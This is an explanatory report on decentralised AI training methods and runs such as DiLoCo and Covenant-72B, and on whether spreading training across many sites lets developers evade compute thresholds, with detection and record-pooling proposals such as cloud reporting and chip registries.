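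Streaming DiLoCo still kept all the sites in step, so one slow or broken site could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for any that are nearly ready, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that drops out can rejoin later.

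They tested the method by simulating frequent breakdowns. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips will have a failure roughly every 26 seconds. Under those conditions, ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the new method with eight groups of chips. The finished models scored about the same on tests of text and images. The method also worked with two types of Google chip in the same run, and with extra chips that were available only part of the time.

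Google did this research for reasons such as coping with failures and using older chips, but the results also suit a network of strangers whose machines differ and may join or leave during training. The experiments simulated the failures of a very large cluster but used only thousands of chips. The largest by compute trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or half as much as INTELLECT-1. Google has not publicly shown that the method works at the frontier.

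### The cost of adding sites

These methods work well over long distances, but they use compute less efficiently as the number of separate copies grows. In the first DiLoCo experiments, going from eight copies to 64 used eight times as much compute and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The method is not the only cause, since ordinary training also has diminishing returns from processing more text at each step.

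Charles and colleagues measured the effect more carefully by giving every method the same amount of text. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, merged the copies every 30 steps, and compared the loss, the prediction error from which perplexity is calculated. With eight copies the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest. With two copies, models with more than about 2 billion parameters had slightly lower loss than in ordinary training, including in further tests at 4 and 10 billion.

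With four copies, however, the loss was 0.3 per cent higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2 per cent higher at 4 billion and 0.3 per cent higher at 10 billion, so the gap did not keep shrinking as the models grew. This may be partly because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two larger models instead of searching for the best ones.

A difference of 1 per cent sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with extra compute that even this much is expensive to recover. Charles and colleagues summarised their results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and M copies:

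L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

They used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². To cancel out the effect of M copies, N has to grow by a factor of M^0.118, and compute by the square of that factor, M^0.236. Eight copies therefore need about 1.6 times as much compute as one.

Based on the same study, Epoch AI estimated that training with eight copies takes 1.5 times as much compute. It extrapolated this to about six times for 10,000 sites, whereas the formula gives almost nine. Neither figure for 10,000 is reliable, because Charles and colleagues never used more than eight copies and the formula ignores their finding that the proportion of extra compute falls as models grow. The estimates for eight are more reliable. An organisation with a few large sites wastes relatively little compute, while a large group of small contributors may waste a great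 deal.

This loss makes scattering a run less attractive as a way around a compute threshold. The legal threshold is based on the number of operations, however efficiently the developer uses them. If a scattered run needs 1.5 times as many operations to produce a given model, it reaches 10^25 FLOP with a less capable model than a centralised run would. Its developer would have to conceal a larger total to produce an equally capable model.

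### The largest decentralised runs

As of December 2026, the largest decentralised run on public record appears to be Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March. They trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens). That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 took and almost five times the 10^23 FLOP that the EU uses as a sign of a general-purpose model.

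| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | approved contributors |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | anyone |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | anyone |

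Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The run merged the work of up to 20 contributors at a time, and 16.9 on average, with at least 70 taking part in total. The chips alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging data for about 70 seconds over ordinary internet connections. They were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, even though Covenant-72B was seven times as large.

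Covenant AI, the company behind the run, achieved this mostly through compression. In each block of 4,096 numbers, a contributor sent only the 64 largest changes and rounded each to two bits. It kept everything it had left out and added this to its next update, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. The compression made each exchange more than 146 times smaller.

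Opening the run to strangers also meant that a contributor might send useless work or copy someone else's. A program called Gauntlet tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and whether they helped more with the text assigned to the contributor than with other text. It ranked the contributors and selected whose updates to include. Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for supplying computing power, coordinated the contributors.

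Anyone could join the run, but Covenant AI organised it. Its researchers designed the model, selected the text and changed the training settings when progress slowed. They published N and D, and a government could have asked them for both if they hadn't. So although the organiser didn't need to approve contributors, the run doesn't show that a large run can work without an organiser.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, was about as good as centrally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 per cent for K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Training LLaMA-2-70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B came close to its performance with little more than half the compute.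 But Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and methods and training data had improved a good deal by 2026. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for such differences.

Earlier runs show that more compute does not guarantee a better model. Nous Research's Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but answered only 24.2 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly, which is no better than guessing among the test's four options. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent, and Epoch AI rates its overall ability as similar to that of a model from the same period trained with about as much compute.

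Pluralis Research tested whether consumer hardware could train a large model. *Agora* (2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips. A consumer chip has too little memory to hold a large model, so the company gave each machine one piece of it, and no participant ever held all the weights. The run used less than half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth as much as Covenant-72B, so consumer machines remain well behind networks of data-centre chips.

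Later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a computer can do without exchanging data at every step and with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they couldn't tell whether the decentralised method was responsible. Prime Intellect then carried out its larger INTELLECT-3 run centrally.

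An open project can also be centralised. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on compute donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters on each token and was to train on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times as much as Covenant-72B used, so a single donor provided more compute than any group of contributors had pooled.

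### How much compute a network could gather

In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It estimated that the compute used in these runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, or 600,000-fold in total, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. Decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, which Epoch AI doubted.

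Epoch AI did not expect communication to be the obstacle. INTELLECT-1 had used only two of the available techniques, infrequent merging and moderate rounding. Epoch AI estimated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections. The larger model would need correspondingly more text, so the compute could increase 64-fold. Continuing to train while the sites exchange updates could double the model's size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. Developers have not yet tried all the techniques together at that scale, and Epoch AI expects some to fail, but it concluded that decentralised training at the frontier is technically feasible.

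The harder problem is finding enough chips. For comparison, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and about as much as training GPT-4 took.

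Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's figures directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. Folding@home's peak came from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, which did not have to exchange model updates. If training ran at only 40 per cent of the peak rate, about what INTELLECT-1 got from its chips, the total would be roughly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. A project would also have to keep its volunteers at peak numbers for the whole hundred days.

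Bitcoin suggests that decentralised training runs could grow much larger. Epoch AI values the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But people bought that equipment because mining earned them bitcoins, and it cannot train language models. The comparison therefore shows only how much hardware strangers will buy for a shared network if it pays them well enough.

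A third approach is to count the chips that already exist. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres each held about 300,000 of these, or less than 2 per cent. Many of the other chips may be idle for long periods, but a decentralised project could obtain only a small fraction of them. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also became longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as before. Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

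Epoch AI may have overestimated how large the networks already were. While Covenant-72B was training, Epoch AI estimated the network's throughput at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. According to Lidin and colleagues, 20 contributors would process about 236 million tokens in each round of just over 21 minutes. For a model of this size, that is about 8 × 10^16 operations per second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. By this measure, the largest network was almost 4,000 times smaller than a frontier data centre.

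Covenant-72B's total would have to grow 21-fold to reach 10^25 FLOP and 210-fold to reach 10^26. At twentyfold growth a year from March 2026, a decentralised run would cross the European threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year. Recent growth has been much slower, at roughly fivefold a year, based on the eightfold increase from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B over about 15 months. At that rate, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in the middle of 2029. If Covenant-72B still held the record in December 2026, growth over the previous two years was less than threefold a year.

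The compute gap between Covenant-72B and the frontier depends on which leading model is used for comparison. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 2,000 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier with under 10^26 FLOP, which is less than 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B, and backslashN quotes Anthropic as adding that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. A network that matched the compute of those Claude models would still need Anthropic's methods and data to match their abilities.

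## What scattering a run conceals and what it leaves visible

A developer that spreads a training run over many sites needs at least as many chips as one that keeps it in a single building, and somewhat more if the sites rarely exchange data. Paying for those chips, powering them and cooling them each leave evidence that a government could collect without relying on the developer's own report.

To work out a run's total from such traces, officials must establish how much computing capacity exists, who is using it and which sites are working on the same model. Scattering does little to hide a large site's capacity. It mainly makes the sites harder to connect with one another, and how much harder depends on who owns them.

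| Trace | A company's own large sites | Many small or rented sites |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and heat | more sites, all still visible | much weaker |
| Electricity | same total, more grid connections | weaker at each site |
| Chip purchases | same or larger | same or larger, but more buyers |
| Financing | same or slightly larger | divided, or paid as rent |
| Cloud billing | none | divided among providers |
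| Network links | stronger | ordinary internet traffic |
| Staff | more people involved | fewer builders, more outsiders |
| Released model | unchanged | unchanged |

### Buildings, heat and electricity

Analysts without official powers can already measure large data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff do so from satellite images, local permits and company statements. They look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then confirmed they had found the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

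Analysts can also estimate how much computing a site can do from its cooling equipment. They count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and work back to the power that the computers draw. They then estimate the number of chips from that power and the type of chip the owner probably has. For one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI reckons that its figures for the power supply to a site's computers fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

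Epoch AI's database of data centres has grown quickly. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), it began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI chips delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, although the true share could be anywhere between 30 and 79 per cent. A study listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model of data centres that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

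The method misses some compute, and scattering a run could make it miss more. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts and that these could add up to a significant amount of compute. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

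A building also doesn't show who is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists the site at the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls the heat from chips difficult to mask, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. An infrared image can therefore show that a data centre is in use, but not whether its chips are training a model.

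A rich developer that scattered a very large run would leave more of this evidence. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Most sites would roughly match or exceed the size of the biggest AI data centres operating when Epoch AI wrote the study. The developer would also need permits from many local authorities and a grid connection at every site.

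Runs near the legal thresholds are much smaller. Omaha has 237 megawatts for its computers, about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 29,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would draw about 35 megawatts, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would draw about 3.5. Both would be too small for Epoch AI to cover well, even if the developer put all the chips in one building. A 100-day run on the scale Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra would need roughly 325 megawatts.

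Satellite images are therefore useful for the largest runs but miss many that the law covers, whether or not anyone scatters them. Electricity records could fill part of the gap, because power consumption rises with computing. But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that smaller violations may require more precise monitoring of energy use.

### Chips and money

Scattering a run changes how developers can use compute but cannot reduce the number of chips they need. Kryś and colleagues make this point about low-communication training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* and conclude that export controls on chips remain relevant.

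When one company equips all the sites it uses, the chip sellers' records show roughly how much capacity it has, wherever the chips end up. But the thirty providers that lent computers to INTELLECT-1 had no common purchase that an official could find. Chips also need a lot of specialised equipment around them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that public statements and private documents from that equipment's suppliers could help reveal hidden data centres.

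Large developments are also expensive enough to attract attention from investors and the press. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Spreading the same capacity over several sites would not reduce the cost. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the network connecting the sites added less than 1 per cent to construction costs.

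A company's spending puts an upper limit on its training compute, but the total for any one model could be far lower, because the same chips may serve customers, run experiments or train several models in turn. Anthropic published figures in September on how it allocates compute because outsiders had no other way to see this. Accounts are more useful for finding contradictions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which an inspector might reasonably doubt.

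### Cloud records and network links

A developer that splits rented work among several cloud providers also splits the billing records. Kryś and colleagues call splitting the work "compute structuring" when it is meant to keep each part below a regulatory threshold. They think low-communication training makes this significantly more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

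A provider might notice that a customer's machines were exchanging large amounts of data with machines elsewhere. But it would see only one end of the exchange, so Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. In 2025 they judged that work on know-your-customer rules and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

The only new trace that scattering can create is the connections between sites. Developers that synchronise their sites after every batch of text need dedicated fibre-optic cables. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example uses 4,800 kilometres of them, and the developer would need permits to build across state lines. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has said that Microsoft alone signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

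But a new connection does not always require new construction. The United States already has a great deal of unused "dark fibre" in the ground, which Kryś and colleagues expect large cloud companies to be able to use. Low-communication training can do without dedicated cables, as when Covenant-72B was trained by exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. The only sign left on the network is then the pattern of traffic. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet service providers could look for suspicious patterns, but acknowledges that competent adversaries might evade detection.

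### People and the finished model

Building the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, took a few thousand construction workers and around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A company that builds on several sites involves more workers, contractors and local officials, all of whom learn that a large data centre is going up. Few of them will know what the chips are for or which other sites are involved. If the company rents existing capacity instead, it doesn't need to involve builders.

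The engineers who run the training are better placed to know the total compute, and scattering the run gives them extra scheduling and synchronisation work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on such people for information about undeclared chips and secret training runs, reasoning that they may themselves fear what they are building. A run open to the public is almost impossible to keep secret because the organiser has to advertise for contributors.

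Outsiders can learn as much from a finished model whether it was trained in one building or thirty, but the model is poor evidence of the total compute used to train it. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, comparing it with roughly 10^27 for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure for leading models is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra but, judging by the figure that Kaplan disclosed four days later, more than ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. People outside Anthropic had been using some of those models for months without being able to tell that they had been trained with so much less compute.

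When a developer releases a powerful model, a regulator can at least suspect that a large run took place. The European Commission could then ask questions or designate the model. It would not have this clue if the developer kept the model for its own use.

### The case that the fears are overstated

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, think governments can cope with scattered training. They called the fears overstated in Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. According to the article, even if a run could use many locations, only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough compute for a frontier model. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went.

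A developer without its own data centres would have to rent from companies that record their customers' use, and a programme for sharing those records could expose anyone who split a run among several companies. Building data centres in secret would be difficult because of the cost and the shortage of chips and suitable sites, and each one would still be too big to hide. The article argues that if a developer made the sites small enough to hide, it would have to connect them with huge amounts of fibre, and people would notice the construction. Future models would need about ten times more compute, which would make concealment even harder.

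The point about ownership is fairly sound for frontier runs. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers combined probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest may also belong largely to the same dozen owners, but they rent it to other customers, so an official would need the owners' records as well as their names. Epoch AI also thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for others to rent.

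Chip ownership is a weaker safeguard at the legal thresholds. About 2,900 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and that is less than 0.02 per cent of the world's stock as Epoch AI counted it in late 2025. Presumably, many more than a dozen organisations could obtain them.

Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as long as they can find the power. For runs above 10 gigawatts, it expects them to combine sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each. It also notes that companies still plan several multi-gigawatt data centres by 2030, even though training across campuses is becoming easier. Low-communication methods would allow much smaller sites, but nobody has publicly shown that they work at the frontier. The sites used for the largest runs will therefore probably remain visible for some time.

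Low-communication training weakens the fibre argument more than any of the others. The article mentions DiLoCo but assumes that small sites would still need enormous connections, and Streaming DiLoCo and the Covenant-72B run both undermine that assumption. Cables remain good evidence of a conventional run by a large company, but their absence would not rule out a scattered run by someone else.

The prediction that concealment will become harder applies to developers trying to keep up with the frontier. A run just above a fixed compute threshold becomes easier to hide over time, because it needs less power. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. If the two trends describe similar sites, each megawatt delivers about 1.4 times as much computing every year, and a run of 10^26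 FLOP needs roughly 30 per cent less power than it did a year earlier. Algorithms are also improving, so a run of the same size produces a more capable model.

Transformer's article makes one exception for reinforcement learning, which requires fewer updates between chips than pretraining does. A shift towards it could remove the need for large sites and conspicuous cables. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that people did not yet understand this kind of training well. Epoch AI has since written that much of the compute in a 10-gigawatt cluster would in practice go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

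This exception matters more as the later stages of training grow. Generating attempts at problems can take up most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and it is much the same work as answering customers' questions, so an analyst cannot easily tell the two apart from a building and its power consumption. The developer still needs the chips, so purchase and billing records matter more than overhead imagery.

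### The case that governments will lose sight of training

Kryś and colleagues expect distributed and decentralised training to make large runs harder to detect. They worry most about fully decentralised networks, because a government would have no obvious organiser to question. They still consider compute relevant, and they expect the large cloud companies to keep leading, partly because those companies can quickly adopt any useful method that a decentralised project invents.

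Ansari is more pessimistic, calling the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable, centralised data centres "increasingly fragile". Ansari writes that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable to governments within a decade. The same survey cites Mueller, who goes further and argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". On that view, a government could control AI compute as a general capability only by controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

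Mueller's objection is strongest against a plan to govern all computing. Rules for advanced AI have a narrower target, because large training runs still need many specialised chips. *The Closing Window* describes distributed training as one of the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, but adds that the run would still need a lot of compute in total.

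Rahman (2026) examined this possibility in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on advanced AI. The modelling suggests that developers could cross existing thresholds on scattered hardware at extra cost, and that a combination of countermeasures could restore monitoring. It extrapolates well beyond any publicly tested run, since Covenant-72B reached only about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP. The result is a reason to prepare for such runs, but it is not evidence that one has taken place.

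Epoch AI doubts that independent networks can gather enough chips for frontier runs, but it says that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, regulation cannot reliably cover models small enough for such networks to train.

### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement disappears once the actor's resources are specified. Heim and Pilz mainly describe companies that can afford frontier runs, and Kryś and colleagues agree that these companies will stay ahead. Such a company gains little secrecy by scattering its chips, because officials already know its name and every new site adds permits and grid connections. A group with very little money cannot assemble enough chips to cross the thresholds. The dispute is about organisations in between, which could obtain thousands or tens of thousands of chips without building anything enormous.

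For those organisations, concealment depends largely on whether anyone tracks the chips. Heim and Pilz base their case on what governments could do with purchase records and shared cloud data. Kryś and colleagues doubt that the necessary systems will be ready in time. If officials know who holds the chips, they can investigate a collection of small sites as readily as one large site. Otherwise they have to rely on buildings, heat and power consumption, the traces that spreading a run across small sites weakens most.

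The answer also depends on how high the threshold is. Transformer's article discusses runs that might draw five gigawatts by 2030, whereas Rahman's modelling concerns the compute totals in existing and proposed rules. The gap between the two may soon widen. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and that McCandlish expects this to bring more Claude models under regulation. Sacks objects that such a threshold could impose costs on smaller developers.

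A lower threshold would cover efficient models that California's current rule misses. It would also cover runs that need only a few megawatts, which satellites are unlikely to pick out among the world's data centres. For runs of that size, regulators would have to rely on records of chips and cloud use, employees, and developers' own reports.

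## Rules that would add up scattered compute

Dean Ball's main example of a rule that scattering could defeat was a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires companies that rent out computers to verify their customers' identities. California's SB 1047 would have required these checks whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2024. Both proposals singled out customers who might be training large models, because checking every customer would have been very burdensome. Ball objected in Hyperdimensional that anyone who wants to avoid the checks can use the compute limit to work out how much work to give each data centre. Each data centre could then apply the rule correctly without learning that the customer's total was over the limit.

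Splitting the work across facilities makes the total compute harder for outsiders to notice, but it doesn't reduce the developer's duties, because the AI Act and SB 53 apply to a model's total wherever the chips are. A rule that counts each facility's compute separately adds it up at the wrong level. The alternatives are to add it up by customer, chip owner or company.

### How banks add up deposits

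Banking authorities have dealt with the same problem for decades. An American bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. Customers who wanted to avoid the report split large deposits into smaller ones, which is called structuring, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime even when the money comes from legal business. A bank must also add up the cash deposits it knows one person made on the same day, including at different branches. Over longer periods, its software looks for patterns such as repeated deposits just below the limit, and its staff report suspicious ones. Because every bank reports to FinCEN, investigators can connect deposits at banks that have never been in contact.

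Compute structuring takes its name from this practice. Cloud companies start in a better position than banks because they have billing records. A training run also lasts for weeks or months, which gives an investigator time to step in. But no office receives reports from every compute provider, as FinCEN does from banks.

A single cloud company can add up part of a customer's scattered compute on its own. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which each provider would keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This would deal with Ball's example if one company owned all the data centres involved, but a customer who rented from several companies would have a separate total at each.

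### Pooling the records of several cloud companies

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes adding up compute totals across companies. Cloud providers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers instead of names if necessary. The reports would contain technical measurements, most of which providers already collect.

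A program would first screen out jobs that are too small or slow to matter. It would compare each job with minimum values for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reached all three minimums would count as training, and a job that reached only one or two would count as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a minimum total of 10^24, so that the program keeps jobs as small as a hundredth of the threshold, which would not trigger the rule by themselves.

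The program would then look for jobs that could be parts of one run. It would add up the compute of a customer's jobs that ran one after another, since each could have continued training the weights from the job before. It would do the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Then it would combine both kinds. If any sum exceeded the legal threshold, or the combined rate was too high, the central body would inspect the customer.

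Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and an invented customer rents chips from three companies.

| Job | Provider | Days | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first company | 1 to 60 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| B | second company | 1 to 60 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| C | third company | 61 to 100 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **100 days** | **10.5 × 10^24** |

All three jobs are well above the screening minimum, which would be 10^23 in this case. Jobs A and B, which ran side by side and exchanged data, total 7.5 × 10^24. Job A followed by C totals 7.0 × 10^24, and B followed by C totals 6.5 × 10^24. Each of these sums is below the threshold. The sum passes the threshold only when the program adds all three jobs, which total 1.05 × 10^25, and none of the three companies could have calculated that total from its own records.

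The result would justify an inspection but would not prove that the customer had broken a rule. The customer might have trained three unrelated models, which the law counts separately. An inspector would have to check whether the same weights had passed through all three jobs.

The combined-rate test is much stricter. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, because a slower one would be out of date. They would therefore cap the rate so that a run would take at least three years. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the cap would be about 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 260 H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed. The customer in the example averaged more than eleven times this rate over its hundred days.

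Many customers who never trained a model near the threshold would also exceed it, since 260 chips is within the range Ball says a university may own. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer runs, because only a few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable at the frontier, but the same test at 10^25 FLOP would involve far more customers.

### What pooled records would miss

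Seferis and Fist argue that their method would catch the ways of dividing a run that they consider plausible. Their best point is that a customer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training needs. But they have not tested the method on real cloud records, and they say that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Such programs become less accurate when training is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who are trying to mislead them.

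The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies could host a frontier run. Many more could presumably host a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the total would leave out any compute rented from a provider outside the pool. Shared reporting exists only in part, and it would need cooperation between countries because customers can rent compute abroad. Seferis and Fist think that it is technically easy and politically hard, but they suggest that providers could start exchanging information voluntarily.

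Their calculation begins with a single customer, so it depends on the identity checks. If a developer rented through several companies that it controlled, the central body would have to know who ultimately owned them. Ansari includes this "beneficial ownership" in the information that a KYC rule should collect, as banks already do. A decentralised run is harder to add up because its contributors are different people. Separate totals for each contributor to Covenant-72B, for example, would have shown only fragments of the run, even though it was openly advertised.

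Seferis and Fist named one case their method would miss: training in which the separate jobs exchange almost no data. They thought this was a distant prospect because the experiments they knew of involved models of at most a billion parameters and reduced communication about 500-fold. They argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data between sites. Covenant-72B was a far larger model, and its training combined rare exchanges with heavy compression. Its traffic was still far from zero, but the method's margin of safety is smaller than Seferis and Fist supposed.

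A regulator could respond by adding up all of a customer's large jobs, however little data passed between them. This would count a training run's jobs together only if one customer had rented them all. It would also cause more false alarms, because large companies often run unrelated jobs at the same time.

### Keeping track of chips

Cloud records also leave out chips that developers own. A registry would cover these by giving each advanced chip an identifier and recording its owner from manufacture to destruction. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the relevant generations. If one company placed chips in thirty buildings, the registry would still show them under one name. Officials could calculate the most computation those chips could perform in a year, but the registry would not show how the owner had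 used them.

The registry would become inaccurate if owners moved or resold chips without reporting it, and location checks could help correct it. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The survey rates the software version as feasible in the near term, while chips with stronger tamper protection would need more research.

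The United States may soon require something of this kind for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled into China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July 2026 to add the act and two related measures to the annual defence bill. By 9 December, all three were in the House's final version of the bill, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). A Senate hearing about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls had increased support for the three measures in both parties.

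*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be a location check or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. It allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty.

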